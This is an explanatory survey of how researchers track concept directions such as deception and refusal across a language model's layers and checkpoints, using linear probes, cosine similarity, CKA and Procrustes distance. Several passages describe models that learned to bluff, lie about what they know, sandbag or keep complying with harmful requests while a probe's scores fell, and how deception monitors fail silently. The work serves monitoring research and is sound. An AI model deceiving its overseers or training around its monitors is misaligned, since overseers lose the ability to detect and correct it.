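# Tracking safety-relevant concepts across a language model's layers and checkpoints

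## What it means for a concept to stay the same inside a model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its next word from them. Interpretability researchers have found that a concept such as deception, harmfulness or refusal often corresponds to a direction in these activations, meaning that activations on inputs that involve the concept lie further along it than activations on other inputs. Researchers can use the direction to monitor the model, by flagging replies whose activations lie far along it, or to steer the model, by adding or removing the direction. But they find the direction at one layer in one version of the model, and developers keep changing their models. Whether it still represents the same concept at another layer, or after more training, is partly an empirical question and partly a question of how "the same" is defined.

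Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, were concerned that a model may write harmless-looking text while its internal reasoning is misaligned. To detect deception, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's activations. One dataset used contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and another used simple roleplaying scenarios. If a company attached such a probe to its model, then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on narrower data), the probe might stop flagging deception. The company couldn't tell from that alone whether the model now deceived less, or deceived as much as before and the probe no longer detected it.

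Usually nobody knows which it is, but in *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) built a case where the truth is known. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model logic problems that ask whether a goal follows from some facts and rules. Before the main training, they fitted a probe that distinguished derivable goals from underivable ones with 99% accuracy. Then they trained the model with a reward for answering "derivable", even without a valid proof. In ten runs the model learned to bluff, admitting that a goal was underivable at most a fifth of the time. The original probe, with its cutoff unchanged, now classified 55–98% of the underivable goals as derivable, just as the model did. An auditor who compared the probe with the model's answers would have found that they mostly agreed, and might have concluded that the model believed what it wrote.

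The probe still gave underivable goals lower scores than derivable ones, with averages of +2 to +13 compared with +22 to +27. The problem was its cutoff of zero, which was below the averages for both groups.

### Activations, directions and probes

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers. At each position in the text it keeps a running vector, often thousands of numbers long, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back:

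h(next layer) = h(this layer) + what this layer adds

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls the residual stream the model's "main communication channel" and notes that the length of the residual stream vector grows exponentially with depth in several models, so raw scores at layers 5 and 25 are not on the same scale. A concept's representation can change from layer to layer within a checkpoint (a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training or after a later update) and from checkpoint to checkpoint at a given layer.

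The simplest way to get a concept direction is to run the model on inputs with the concept and inputs without it, average the activations in each group, and subtract. This gives the difference-in-means direction, v = μ₊ − μ₋. A linear probe is a classifier with a score

s(h) = w·h + b,

where training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the offset b, and the probe answers "yes" when the score is above zero. One might expect w and v to point the same way. They need not, as Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*: the difference in means estimates how activations change with the concept (if other factors stay put), while a probe may pick another direction because it detects the concept more accurately. If the length of a reply adds noise along v, for example, a classifier can tilt w to cancel the noise. Anyone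 who compares a probe's weights at one checkpoint with a difference in means at another is partly measuring the difference between two recipes.

Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it, even if the old cutoff then performs badly. This is how the probe in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment could have AUCs of 0.92–0.99 on the bluffing models when its yes-or-no classifications had become useless. Computing AUC also requires labelled positive and negative examples, and a deployed monitor has only scores.

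A fixed probe is one that researchers train at one layer or checkpoint and apply unchanged at another. A retrained probe is one they train from scratch, with labels, at the layer or checkpoint they are testing.

### Which coordinates two representations share

Comparing two directions number by number makes sense only if the 17th number in one vector plays the same role as the 17th in the other. We can't generally assume this, because the axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary. If we apply any rotation R to everything the layers write into the stream, and undo it wherever a layer reads from the stream, every activation h becomes Rh and a concept direction v becomes Rv, but the model's outputs don't change. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that adjacent weights can absorb the rotation. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, a random rotation typically leaves a cosine of magnitude about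 0.016 between v and Rv, so two models with identical behaviour and identical concepts would appear to have nothing in common.

Within a single model this freedom is much smaller. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, explains that the rotation leaves the computation intact only if the same R applies to the input embeddings, every layer and the output head. Rotating layer 12 but not layer 13 would change the computation, because layer 13 adds its output to whatever layer 12 passed on. The layers of one model therefore share coordinates, and a cosine between directions at two layers is meaningful. The cosine may still be low, because a layer can read a concept along one axis and write it back along another. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) found that most of the directions they followed were far more stable across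 layers than expected by chance but still drifted substantially.

Checkpoints of one training run have no such additive link. The later checkpoint began as an exact copy of the earlier one and changed in small steps, so it starts with the same coordinates. But a rotated copy of the model would do equally well on the training objective, so the objective does not correct the axes once they drift. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that separately trained transformers of the same architecture differ by a rotation of the residual stream, and extends the account to checkpoints within a run. Its evidence comes from small models, up to Pythia-70m with 70 million parameters. If it holds more widely, a low cosine between two checkpoints cannot by itself show whether the whole frame rotated and took the concept with it, or the concept moved relative to everything else.

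Independently trained models have neither link. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) traces the question to a 2016 comparison of separately trained image networks. In that comparison, groups of neurons spanned subspaces common to the networks, but the individual basis vectors differed.

In trained models, however, the axes are not quite arbitrary. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates should have no special significance in theory but do in practice. It provisionally attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also starts from the finding that training singles out specific axes. This is only limited help in matching content across training runs. Adam applies the same rule to every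 axis, so shuffling their order gives an equally good model, and a second run has no reason to put the same content on the same axis.

### Five criteria of sameness

People who ask whether a concept is "still there" after an update may mean any of five things, and each needs its own test.

| The concept is the same if ... | Test | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| it has the same direction | Compute the cosine between the two directions, v₁·v₂ / (‖v₁‖‖v₂‖) | Shared coordinates |
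| the same inputs activate it | Run the same texts through both and correlate the two sets of scores | A way to score the concept on each side |
| the same fixed readout works | Apply the old probe, with its old w and b, to the new activations | Shared coordinates and labelled examples |
| it matches after an alignment map | Fit a map from one set of activations to the other, then repeat the cosine or fixed-probe test | Paired activations on the same texts |
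| it has the same causal effect | Add or remove the direction on each side and compare how behaviour changes | Access to the running model and a measure of behaviour |

Features at two checkpoints can have matching directions but respond to different inputs, as *Feature Lottery?* (2026) found with a sparse autoencoder. This kind of network rewrites activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, which in this case had 2,048 entries for one layer of the small model Pythia-160M. Pairing each vector with its closest match at the next checkpoint gave cosine similarities between 0.984 and 1.000 throughout training. But the random starting dictionary already matched the finished one at 0.895, and scores stayed near 1 even where the paired entries responded to unrelated inputs. The paper concludes that the tokens that activate a feature determine its identity.

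That conclusion may be too strong for other settings. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared automatically written descriptions of features matched across layers, and found a similarity of 0.682 for pairs with very similar directions and 0.157 for pairs with dissimilar ones. Most of the strong matches were features for single tokens such as proper names, which are about the easiest features to match. Descriptions are also a weak guide to whether two features are the same. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found three features at different layers of Llama 3.1 that were all labeled "references to coffee" but fired differently on the same text about coffee.

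The opposite mismatch also occurs, where a feature responds to the same inputs but points in a different direction. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder, a dictionary of features that covers two models, on Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning. Nearly all the shared features pointed the same way in both models, but a few thousand out of a million had very low or even negative alignment. The team had not looked into these closely, but suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way.

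A fixed readout can still work after a concept's direction has turned a long way. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning (training by reward) lowered the cosine between the old and new directions for "reasoning versus factual recall" to about 0.45 on average, an angle of about 63 degrees, while the distinction stayed decodable. At that angle, a readout along the old direction keeps 45% of the separation between the two groups, and whether that is enough depends on how widely the activations spread within each group. A readout can also fail when the direction has not turned at all. If an update shifts every activation by the same vector δ, the difference in means and the AUC stay the same and the cosine is exactly 1, but every score moves by w·δ, so the old cutoff is in the wrong place.

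An alignment map deals with both problems by moving the probe along with the coordinates. If new activations relate to old ones by h′ = Ah + c, with A invertible, then a probe with weights A⁻ᵀw and offset b − w·A⁻¹c gives every input the same score as before. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) treat this as a basic requirement on probes and prove that, under mild conditions, models with identical outputs have final-layer activations related by such a map. A concept in a rotated copy of a model therefore counts as the same after alignment, but not when the original probe is applied unchanged. However, real updates do more than change coordinates, and a sufficiently flexible map fitted on few examples can make almost any two sets of activations match.

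None of this shows whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Fel and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs where every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. Ordinary training produced a model that relied on the background, with 51.6% accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background. Penalising that dependence raised the figure to 93% or more, yet under some of the penalties the original background probe still had an AUC near 1, even though the background had mostly lost its causal role. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports something similar in a language model: over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, accuracy on a recall task fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while probes refitted during training showed no trend. The paper warns that finding no trend does not prove that the encoded information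 stayed constant. Conversely, a rotated copy of a model fails the cosine test but passes the causal one, because adding Rv to the copy has exactly the same effect as adding v to the original.

The table omits the retrained probe because a new probe trained on new labels may have learned a different correlate of the concept. Fel and colleagues rank monitors by how much of the original they keep: the same direction, then a new linear probe, a nonlinear one, a different layer, and finally a separate model. The monitors after the first show only that the distinction is still readable somewhere, though that is useful to know. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes a related distinction by grading claims about features, from "statistically encoded" up to accounts that correctly predict new interventions. It notes that a feature's values can be decodable even where nobody can recover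 its direction.

### Silent failures and false alarms

For safety work, the worse mistake is to miss that a monitor has failed. A probe that no longer detects deception raises no flags, just like a working probe on an honest model, so nobody has a reason to investigate. This can happen by accident, as with the bluffing models, or because a model is trained against the probe. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training against a fixed harmfulness probe lowered its scores while the model kept complying with harmful requests, and a newly trained probe could still tell harmful replies from others. Reporting only a fixed probe's AUC can hide such a failure, because the probe may still rank replies well long after its cutoff has stopped working.

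The converse mistake is a false alarm about a concept that has only moved. A researcher sees the cosine fall to 0.45, or a fixed harmfulness probe drop to chance, and reports that fine-tuning has destroyed the model's ability to recognise harmful requests. The result is a delayed release or needless retraining, and after a few such reports a team may stop taking them seriously. Comparing unaligned checkpoints by cosine makes this error more likely. Retrained probes and very flexible maps make false reassurance more likely, because they can succeed by finding a substitute for the original concept.

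Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, gives some idea of how often "moved" is the right diagnosis. He took 42 cases from a test of fixed probes on updated models and trained new probes on the updated activations. The median new probe recovered 98% of the lost performance, so in at least half the cases nearly all of the signal was still in the layer and the old probe had, in his word, "silently" fallen out of alignment with it. His monitors covered harmfulness, high-stakes situations, private information and refusal, but not deception, which is the concept for which labelled examples from the updated model are hardest to get.

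## Finding a deception direction, and whether one model has just one

Before researchers can track "the deception direction" through a model's layers and checkpoints, they have to find it. There are several published methods for doing this, and they can produce quite different vectors in the same model. If the differences are only estimation noise, any of the methods will do. But if the vectors represent different properties, two teams could track "deception" through the same fine-tuning run and reach opposite conclusions, each correct about the property it tracked.

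### From contrasting examples to a vector

Every method starts with two sets of examples that are meant to differ only in the concept. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used. The researcher takes a simple statement, such as one about the blue whale, and inserts it into two copies of a transcript as the model's reply. In one copy, the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and in the other, a deceptive one. The reply is identical in both, so its wording can't reveal which instruction the model received. The label records that instruction, not whether the model lied, and the model didn't write the reply.

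The second choice is the token position, because the residual stream has a separate vector at every token. This recipe uses all the reply's tokens except the last five. It stops at "The blue whale is the", before "largest" or "smallest", so that the probe can't learn whether the statement is true. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) instead add that question after the reply and take the activations at the yes-or-no answer. A vector from that position may reflect the model's judgment of its last reply more than an intention to deceive.

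Most researchers pick one layer to probe, though *Telling FIBS* (2026) fits a separate probe at each of six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that a probe's good score at a layer is a poor reason to pick that layer. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" in a 32-layer Llama model. From layer 4 onward, the probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. On negated statements ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"), the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones, because the direction they had learned combined truth with the presence of the word "not". By the middle layers, probes trained on the same data handled both kinds of statement.

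The last choice is how to turn two groups of activations into one vector. The difference in means, which *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) calls a "mass-mean probe", needs no training. Logistic regression searches for the weights w and offset b that minimise

J(w, b) = (1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ s(hᵢ))),

where s is the probe's score and yᵢ is +1 for deceptive examples and −1 for honest ones. The loss is small when the scores have the right sign and lie far from zero.

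These two methods can give very different directions on the same data without either being wrong. Suppose activations have two coordinates, the difference in means is (1, 1), and the noise within each group has variance 1 on the first coordinate and 9 on the second. If the noise is bell-shaped and independent across coordinates, the best linear classifier divides each coordinate of that difference by its noise variance, which gives (1, 1/9). The angle between the two vectors is 39 degrees.

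Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, statements, tokens and layers to see which choices most affect performance. The pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, the layer 2.7%, the set of statements 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. The layer could matter more across the whole model, because on Gemma they compared only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, all well past the depth where Poulis and colleagues saw probes invert. Two probes with similar AUCs can also point in different directions.

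Poulis and colleagues compared the vectors directly. They trained one set of probes on bare statements and another on the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two sets gave almost orthogonal directions in the same model at the same layer. Probes trained with different wordings of the question had very similar directions, so noise alone can't explain the difference.

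### How the best-known deception probe has held up

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes in settings very different from simple true-or-false statements, including ones where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that the probes' AUCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a cutoff meant to allow 1% false alarms, the reported detection rate was at least 96%.

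Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, replicated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the cutoff. With the correction, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies. The correction doesn't affect the AUCs, because they don't depend on a cutoff.

The kind of lie mattered more. Most earlier evidence came from models that lied because of a prompt, but a developer may worry more about a model that learned to lie in training. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 such models and used their written reasoning to check that they believed what they denied. One reasoned that its user was female, used feminine grammar when translating into French, and then denied knowing the user's gender. The team scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies, where guessing scores 0.5. On prompted lies, the detectors that used activations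 or output probabilities had medians of 0.81 to 0.85. On trained lies, the Goldowsky-Dill probe and an older detector based on output probabilities fell to about 0.5. The "Did you lie?" probe fell less, to 0.65.

A language model that judged the written reasoning scored highest, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the team had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie. The paper concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. The most-studied deception direction may therefore not be the right one to track when training produces the deception.

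### Surface cues in the training examples

Deceptive training examples usually differ from honest ones in other ways too. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected false answers Llama 3.3 70B gave while playing characters such as a flat-earther, and true answers it gave as its normal self. The Goldowsky-Dill instruction-pair probe separated them with an average AUC of 0.862 over 15 characters. But the two groups also had different system prompts. When each character's false answers and the true answers to the same questions both followed that character's prompt, the average fell to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing. The probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on role-playing scenarios fell less, from 0.941 to 0.819.

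They also built tests where the truth conflicts with a suspected cue. In one, the model is told to put its answer in square brackets, but the correct answer breaks this rule and the wrong answer follows it. The instruction-pair probe had an AUC of 0.170 and the role-playing probe 0.393, so both tended to rate the obedient answer as the honest one. The researchers then trained a new probe on data that included cases where the instructions demanded a false answer. It scored 1.000 on this test, as expected given that its training data was designed for the purpose, but it also averaged 0.976 when true and false answers followed the same character's prompt. This suggests that the model already had a more general signal, which the earlier probes missed because of their training data.

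Testing a probe on more data of the same kind doesn't reveal the problem. Jayabahu demonstrates this with a game in which a model should tell a secret bit (0 or 1) to an ally and give the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the required answer are always equal, so a probe that learns only from those conversations receives the same labels for both. With rivals they are always opposite, and therefore

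AUC for the required answer = 1 − AUC for the truth.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it deceived rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies predicted the truth with an AUC of 0.006. A probe also trained on labelled conversations with rivals had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations. With only the first probe, an auditor might have reported that training had erased information about the truth. However, the prompt states the secret bit, so the second probe may be detecting a retained copy of the prompt rather than a belief.

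The same ambiguity affects good results. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) trained separate probes on lies about geography, science and history in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with 12 facts per subject. Each probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers in the other two subjects (AUC 1.0). But every lie followed a prompt that began "Let's play a fiction game", and every honest answer followed a short direct question. Nyoma warns that the probes may have learned this template. The AUC was at least 0.965 at every layer, which fits this warning because even the earliest layers carry information about wording. A classifier trained only on the prompt's text would be a useful control, as it is for harmfulness probes.

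*Rift* also reports a harder test in which both the model family and the way of eliciting lies change between training and testing. The mean AUC was 0.821, compared with 0.933 when only the family changed. Something beyond the template seems to carry over, but probably less than the perfect scores suggest.

### One abstract direction or several

One explanation for these results is that a model has a single abstract representation of deception, and each training set yields that direction mixed with different surface features. Another is that the model separately represents several things that we call "deception".

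Yoo and Skapars (2026) provide some support for the first explanation in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios, using layer 15 activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged over each reply, and applied it to three other datasets. The probe's AUC was 0.874 on Insider Trading Confirm, 0.706 on Insider Trading Report and 0.606 on Sandbagging.

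They then broke the role-playing activations into principal components, which are directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Probes trained on the target datasets' own labels, using only the top 100 components, reached AUCs of 0.869 to 0.950, so those components contained the information needed to detect deception in the targets. The researchers next searched for components that would make the role-playing probe transfer, adding at each step the one that most improved its AUC on the target. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average, and the probe reached 0.929 on Insider Trading Report and 0.832 on Sandbagging. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations.

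That search needs labelled examples of the new kind of deception, which a monitor's developers may not have. So Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how well that contrast would generalise. Nineteen components received the highest observed rating in two separate runs. A probe restricted to these components scored 0.881 on Insider Trading Report, closing 78% of the gap between the original probe's score and the search's. On Sandbagging it scored 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. The third dataset had little room for improvement.

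This is good evidence that surface features were obscuring a transferable signal, but weaker evidence that the signal was a single direction. Only five components appeared in the searches for more than one dataset. The searches on the full datasets found sets of 13, 7 and 14 components out of 100, and random sets of those sizes would have about three or four components in more than one set. The small overlap doesn't prove that the datasets need different directions, because different components may work equally well. The study covers only one model and one training set, and it didn't test whether the components affect behaviour.

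Natarajan and colleagues favour several directions. They wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The probe from the standard instruction pair had a mean AUC of 0.689, and the best single alternative had 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset gave 0.797, though picking the best of 16 after seeing the results would raise the average even if the probes differed only by luck. On synthetic data where the type was known beforehand, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases. But there probably aren't 16 separate directions, because scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated at 0.84 to 0.97.

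Refusal raises a similar question, and there researchers have compared the vectors directly. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) studied three reasons a model may decline to answer: the question is ambiguous, the model lacks the knowledge, or the request is harmful. For each reason, they wrote 64 pairs of questions that shared a template and used the difference in means to find a direction in Qwen3-4B. At the layers where each direction affected behaviour most, the cosine similarities were 0.163 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, 0.190 between missing knowledge and harm, and 0.092 between ambiguity and harm.

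These cosines are low, but random directions in this model's 2,560 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The paper concludes that the three directions share a component, and steering the model with one direction sometimes changed the other kinds of abstention. The cosines may also understate the overlap, because they compare vectors from different layers (17, 19 and 20) and because noise in both estimates pulls a cosine towards zero. If, for each direction, estimates from two independent sets of 64 pairs had a cosine of only 0.5 with each other, a measured cosine of 0.19 between directions would correspond to a true one of about 0.38. The agreement between independent estimates of the same direction is the noise ceiling, and a low cosine is hard to interpret without it.

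*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two explanations. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes for five kinds of truth, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds, transferred well to each other. They did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. Yet a probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them. When the researchers removed the general directions from the activations, they could still find directions that detected truth in one domain and were close to useless in the others. The model therefore has both general and domain-specific directions, and a probe trained on one dataset can learn a mixture of them. This means a model can have a common direction even when two probes fail to transfer, and can have more than one direction even when they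 succeed.

I find this more convincing than either simple explanation, at least for truthfulness. I am less sure that strategic deception has the same structure, because most of these datasets are about false statements, and a model can deceive without saying anything false.

### What a claim of identity has to specify

Anyone claiming that "the deception direction" survived an update should therefore say which examples, tokens, layer and fitting method they used to find it. Even if all of these stay the same, refitting the probe each time can mislead. Jayabahu tried 14 system prompts on one Llama model without changing its weights. Refitted probes had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000 for the truth in rival conversations, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On one prompt, both probes classified ally conversations perfectly, but on the same rival conversations the refitted probe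 scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. If these had been 14 checkpoints, the refitted probes would have suggested large changes in what the model represented. Fixed probes aren't always better, though. When the model had to infer the bit instead of reading it in the prompt, a fixed probe fell to 0.282 in one case where a refitted one reached 1.000.

The cosine also needs care. Ying and colleagues found values near zero even between probes that transferred with an AUC of 0.99, because the activations hardly vary along most of their 8,192 dimensions and a probe's weights there are largely noise. They used a weighted version instead:

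cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb)),

where a and b are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so it measures whether the same inputs activate them. It explained 98% of the variance in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

An update can also make probes worse at detecting one kind of deception but not another. Ying and colleagues compared Llama 70B before and after the training that turns a base model into a chat model. Probes trained on factual and other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 before and 0.62 after, but they still worked well on one another's kinds of truth. Testing only factual lies would therefore have missed the decline.

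Finally, tracking a single vector may not be enough. Ying and colleagues extracted five general truth directions from the combined datasets, all at right angles to each other and each accurate across the domains. If an update destroyed the first direction but left the other four intact, a cosine computed on the first would make the concept look lost, even though a monitor built on the second would still work as before.

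## Comparing whole layers with CKA and Procrustes distance

To track a concept direction, researchers need labelled examples and have to choose tokens, a layer and a fitting method. They need none of these to compare whole layers. They run the same texts through both layers, or through one layer at two checkpoints, and compute a single score for how similar the two sets of activations are. The two most common scores are centered kernel alignment (CKA) and Procrustes distance. Because of how they are calculated, neither can show that every concept in the layer has survived, even when it rates the activations as very similar.

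### Two scores from one matrix

X is the matrix of the first layer's activations, with one row per input and one column per coordinate, after subtracting each column's average. Y is built the same way from the second layer, with the inputs in the same order. Both scores depend on YᵀX, which measures how each coordinate of one layer varies with each coordinate of the other.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed linear CKA as a way to compare neural networks:

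CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Their idea was to compare the relations between inputs instead of the coordinates. The table XXᵀ holds the dot product between every pair of inputs in the first layer, and YYᵀ holds the same for the second. CKA is the cosine between these two tables, read as long vectors. It is 1 when the tables are proportional, and 0 when no coordinate of X varies with any coordinate of Y.

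Procrustes distance keeps the coordinates but allows one set of activations to rotate or reflect before the comparison:

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖, over all Q with QᵀQ = I.

The best Q has an exact formula. Expanding the square gives

‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀYᵀX),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q, so the task is to make that trace as large as possible. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes, and another rotation or reflection: YᵀX = USVᵀ, where S is diagonal with non-negative entries s₁, s₂ and so on. The trace then equals s₁Z₁₁ + s₂Z₂₂ + …, where Z = VᵀQᵀU. Since Z is itself a rotation or reflection, none of its entries can exceed 1. The trace is therefore largest when Z is the identity, which means Q = UVᵀ, and the distance is

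d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(s₁ + s₂ + …).

If we first scale X and Y so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, the sum s₁ + s₂ + … lies between 0 and 1, and we can call it the Procrustes similarity. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that the numerator of CKA instead sums the squares of these numbers, which gives large shared patterns more weight and small ones less.

Neither score changes if we rotate or reflect a layer's activations. Uniform rescaling doesn't change CKA either, and it doesn't change Procrustes distance if we normalize the scale of the matrices first. Subtracting the average activations removes any shift that is the same for every input. But all of these changes can affect a deployed probe's output.

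Both scores change when some directions stretch more than others. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately. They proved that a score unaffected by any invertible linear map can't distinguish layers that have at least as many coordinates as there are inputs, provided the activations are in general position. Such a score would be useless for comparing 4,096-dimensional activations on 1,000 texts. They also argued that relative scale carries information, since networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large components.

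### Distances and paths through shape space

A distance should satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct route from A to C is never longer than the route through B. The obvious way to turn CKA into a distance, 1 − CKA, does not. For example, if layer A contains one signal, layer C contains an unrelated one, and layer B contains both with equal variance, then CKA is 0.71 between A and B, 0.71 between B and C, and 0 between A and C. The distances from A to B and from B to C add up to 0.59, but the distance from A to C is 1. This matters when clustering checkpoints, because two checkpoints can each be close to a third and still be far from each other.

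Procrustes distance satisfies the triangle inequality. Suppose we rotate C to fit B as closely as possible, then apply the rotation that best fits B to A. The second rotation changes no lengths, so C ends up within d(A, B) + d(B, C) of A. The best direct rotation of C onto A brings it at least as close. The squared distance, which some papers compute, does not have this property. CKA is easy to repair. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, note that the angle whose cosine is CKA satisfies the triangle inequality. In the example above, the two steps are 45 degrees each and the direct distance is 90 degrees, which equals their sum.

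Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) showed in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that the proof works for any set of length-preserving alignments, not just rotations, as long as undoing an allowed alignment, or applying two in a row, gives another allowed alignment. Every such set defines a "shape metric", the distance that remains after the best allowed alignment. If the only allowed alignments are reorderings of the coordinates, two layers count as identical only when their neurons match one to one. Allowing rotations and reflections gives Procrustes distance. Researchers can also "whiten" the activations, so that every direction has the same variance, before rotating them. Any two layers related by an invertible linear map and a shift then count as identical. Adjusting a parameter α gives a smooth range of metrics between this one (α = 0) and ordinary Procrustes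 distance (α = 1).

The set of allowed transformations determines which representations count as the same. The smallest set contains only the identity, so it allows no alignment. That would make little sense for separately trained models, but it is reasonable for two layers of one model, which share coordinates.

With a proper metric, we can treat each layer as a point in shape space and the whole model as a path through those points. The path's length is the sum of the distances between neighbouring layers. If it is much longer than the direct distance between the first and last layers, later layers partly undo the changes made by earlier ones. Xiong and colleagues cite work that measures lengths and angles along such paths to trace how a representation changes with depth, and the same calculation works for a series of checkpoints. However, in the usual Procrustes version, a step that only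 rotates the activations has length zero, so a deception direction could turn by 90 degrees between layers 12 and 13 without lengthening the path.

### A lost concept and a rotated one

A single concept may have little effect on a whole-layer similarity score. Suppose a layer has eleven independent dimensions. Ten have variance 1, and the eleventh, which encodes whether a reply is deceptive, has variance 0.1. If an update replaces the eleventh with random noise of the same variance and leaves the others unchanged, no probe can detect deception from this layer.

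With many inputs, the ten surviving dimensions each contribute a singular value of 1 (after we divide by the number of inputs), and the eleventh contributes 0. The scores are therefore

CKA = 10 / (√10.01 × √10.01) = 10/10.01 = 0.999

Procrustes similarity = 10 / (√10.1 × √10.1) = 10/10.1 = 0.990.

Procrustes similarity falls by exactly the concept's share of the total variance, which here is about 1%. CKA falls by the concept's share of the squared variances, about 0.1%. In a real residual stream, which has thousands of dimensions, a safety-relevant concept may account for a much smaller share. A CKA that stays above 0.99 therefore shows only that the directions with the most variance survived.

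In a second example, the update rotates the activations without losing any information. The rotation is by 90 degrees in the plane formed by the deception dimension and one of the ten others, which might encode reply length. This swaps the deception and length axes, up to a sign. Rotation doesn't affect either score, so both equal 1. But a fixed probe on the old deception axis now measures length. Its AUC for deception is 0.5 if length and deception are unrelated, and the cosine between the old and new deception directions is 0.

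A probe retrained on the new activations would work as well as the original did. So would the original probe after the Procrustes rotation Q had moved it to the new axis, and some researchers repair probes this way. A score of 1 is therefore the right answer for someone comparing two separately trained models, since the rotation only relabels the axes. If a company's monitor reads fixed coordinates, though, the same rotation would make it fail completely, and neither score would show the failure.

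### Outliers and dominant directions

CKA can also collapse when nothing important has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a set of activations with a copy in which they moved some of the inputs a distance c in one direction. They proved that as c grows, CKA approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (‖m‖² / average ‖x‖²) × √D,

where ρ is the share of inputs that stay put, m is the average activation of those inputs, and D is the effective number of dimensions in the original activations. This limit is usually small. If only one input out of n moves, it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so a single extreme input among tens of thousands can push CKA close to zero.

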